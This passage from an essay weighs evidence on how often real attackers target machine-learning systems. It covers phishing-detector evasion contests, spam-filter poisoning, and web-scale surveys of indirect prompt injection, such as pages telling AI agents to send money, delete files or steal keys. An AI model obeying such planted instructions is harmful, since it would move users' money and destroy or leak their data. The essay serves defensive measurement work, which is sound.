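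The third case is a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Researchers often measure the effort of an attack by its number of queries, and by that measure the first team's attack took the least. But that team consisted of two specialists who finished on the last of the competition's 42 days, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The attacks mainly required expertise and time, which an outsider could have. The competition therefore suggests that criminals are able to evade such detectors, though they may seldom need to.

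The cost argument has also been more accurate than some predictions. Apruzzese and colleagues cite Gartner's 2020 forecast that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned data, stolen models or altered inputs. The scarcity of public reports is evidence against a claim that large. If the forecast had been right, even a world with only 10,000 cyberattacks a year would have had 3,000 attacks on models, and a reporting probability of 0.003 would have produced about nine public cases a year. MITRE has recently added about two a year.

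### Have agents and cheap AI help changed the costs?

Most of this evidence dates from before AI agents were common, and later papers have added less than their dates suggest. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects intruders in computer networks, states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients against such systems. It bases this on the 2022 work by Apruzzese and colleagues, not on a new search.

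Gradients may also be the wrong thing to look for. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes to a file, test them and keep whichever works best. This takes more attempts than following a gradient, but they can be automated.

AI has probably lowered one of the main costs of attacking machine learning models. In 2022 Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part of an attack was building a tool that could produce many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common, rather than calculating an evasive input. Coding agents now do the sort of programming needed for such a tool quickly and for little money. However, they also help criminals write phishing emails and break into ordinary software, so phishing would still be better value if both kinds of attack became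 ten times cheaper.

Prompt injection, by contrast, has always been easy. The attacker writes a sentence and puts it on a web page, without needing a gradient, a copy of the model or any expertise. Agents have increased the potential reward, because an agent with a payment account can send money, unlike a chatbot that only summarises pages. If attackers weigh effort against reward, there should be few elaborate attacks on classifiers but many crude prompt injections. Researchers can check the second prediction because the web is public.

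### What people found when they looked

Long before agents existed, Google looked for attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter, which learned partly from users who marked messages as spam or not spam. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how spammers reported huge numbers of their own emails as "not spam" so that the filter would learn to let their emails through. Google counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, and regularly saw such attempts from the most advanced groups.

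Four attempts against one product in a few months is a high rate compared with anything in the public databases. Google could see them because it received all the reports and had a team watching for abuse. A smaller company that retrained its filter on users' feedback might have noticed only that the filter had got worse. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the four attempts worked. The same article describes model stealing and membership inference only through academic research, which could mean that nobody had tried them on Google or that nobody had noticed.

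Several teams have since searched the web for prompt injections. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Software first looked for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI", but most matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection. Google's model Gemini then judged whether the text belonged naturally on the page, and people checked the results.

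Google found pranks, attempts to improve a site's ranking, requests that AI agents stay away, and instructions meant to add helpful context to a summary. It also found a few attempts to steal data and some instructions to delete the reader's files, most of them apparently experiments or jokes by individual site owners. The number of malicious pages grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave neither that number nor its share of the total, so the growth is hard to judge. It could easily be chance if the number was small, for example if it rose from 25 pages to 33.

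Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on its own monitoring data in March 2026 and described twelve cases. One page contained instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Another advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount and contained 24 hidden attempts to convince an AI system that the ad had already passed review. The most common aim overall was to make an AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content checks (9.5%). The categories that Unit 42 rates as high or critical severity add up to at least 38%, but it did not give the total number of pages, so these percentages can't be converted into a number of attacks.

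The security company Forcepoint ran a similar search and verified ten cases, including attempts at financial fraud and the theft of access keys, which it describes in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint did see the same wording on several sites, which suggested that some people were using shared tools.

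In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases. They found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 as injections, on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. They found more using Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387. They sorted the injections by apparent aim, and an injection could have more than one.

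| Apparent aim | Injections | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them write nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 27% |
| Exposing visitors that are AI bots | 3,096 | 20% |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promoting a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 | 10% |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% |

The share of malicious injections depends on what counts as malicious. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption, promotion and data theft as offensive, and these make up between 58% and 68% of the total, depending on how much the groups overlap. But the most common injection is an instruction to return random numbers, which a site owner may have added to annoy companies that copy the site without permission. Only about 170 injections, or 1%, are attempts to steal data or run harmful commands. Unit 42's figure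 of 14.2% for data destruction alone is much higher, probably because a security company's monitoring data contains more malicious sites than a general archive does.

Site operators wrote about 80% of the injections in Common Crawl themselves, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the whole collection. One person can create hundreds of injections by adding a line to a site's standard settings, so the number of independent decisions to attack is far smaller than 15,387.

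Few of the injections would have worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials with 13 models, which followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when the page kept its structure. But even at a 1% success rate, an injection that agents read 10,000 times would succeed about 100 times. Nobody publishes how often agents read these pages, so the number of successes is unknown.

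For prompt injection, the shortage of reports was a poor guide to the number of attempts. Thousands were in a public archive before anyone counted them. The evidence also supports the cost argument, because almost all the attempts were crude and very few tried to steal anything. Finding only 13 attempts at data theft is good evidence that thieves weren't filling ordinary web pages with well-known phrases in October 2025. It is much weaker evidence about thieves who use unusual wording, show the text only to AI agents, or email it to one chosen victim.

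### What "no sign of compromise" can mean

Companies often announce that they have found no sign of compromise. The same announcement can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how likely the company's search was to find a compromise. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an intruder altered a company's model. If the company's investigation would find 90% of such changes and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If it would find only 5% of them, the chance falls only to 9.5%, so the public learns almost nothing from the announcement.

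A company could truthfully say it had seen no sign of compromise after comparing every stored weight with a trusted copy. It could say the same if it had checked whether anyone downloaded customers' data but never examined the model, if the logs from the relevant weeks no longer existed, or if it had received no complaints.

Unit 42 acknowledged that it knew of no confirmed case in which hidden text had fooled a working system for checking advertisements. But it was studying web pages, and the company that runs such a system keeps the records of its decisions. Unit 42 would probably not have known of any successes even if every such system had approved the fake glasses advertisement.

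Carlini and colleagues set a better example for such statements in their search for poisoned images, because they reported where they had looked and what they could have missed.

A company can also measure how well its staff detect attacks by staging some. If a test team secretly plants 20 backdoors and the security staff find 18, a later report of "no sign" deserves some trust, at least for backdoors of that type. If the staff find none, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that they would catch fewer than about 14% of similar ones. Such tests provide a measured value for one of the invented numbers in the reporting probability, but they can't cover methods that the test team hasn't thought of.

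### Estimating the cases that nobody has seen

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake without catching them all. They catch 100, mark them and release them. If they later catch 80 and find marks on 20, then about a quarter of the fish in the lake have marks, so the lake holds about 400. This is called capture-recapture, and the formula is

estimated total = (first catch × second catch) / number caught both times.

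Epidemiologists use capture-recapture with two lists of patients instead of two catches of animals, and in principle it would work for attacks. If one database held 60 attacks on models and another held 40, with 12 in both, the estimated total would be 60 × 40 / 12 = 200. Together the databases would contain 88 different attacks, so an estimated 112 would be missing from both.

The formula works only if being in one database doesn't make an attack more likely to be in the other. Most existing databases draw on the media, so a widely reported attack tends to appear in several and an unreported one in none. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too small. If the two databases shared 30 attacks instead of 12, the estimate would fall to 80, and the 70 attacks they contain between them would look like a nearly complete record.

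Differences in definition cause the opposite error. If one database collects attacks on chatbots and the other collects attacks on face checks, they may share only one case, and the estimate rises to 2,400. Someone also has to identify which entries describe the same event, which is often impossible when reports are anonymous.

The numbers are also too small for a reliable estimate. With six attacks on one list and five on another, the estimate is 15 if the lists share two attacks and 30 if they share one. If they share none, the formula divides by zero.

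The web searches for prompt injections have much larger counts, but they aren't independent either. Google and Khodayari et al. both searched Common Crawl for typical phrases, and Khodayari et al. took some of their phrases from industry reports. Both searches would miss an injection with unusual wording. Google hasn't published a list of the pages it found, so nobody can count the overlap.

A useful second list would have to come from a different kind of source, such as a confidential reporting channel or random inspections of companies' logs. Even then, the method could estimate only the number of attacks that had some chance of appearing on each list, so it would miss a backdoor that no inspector could find.
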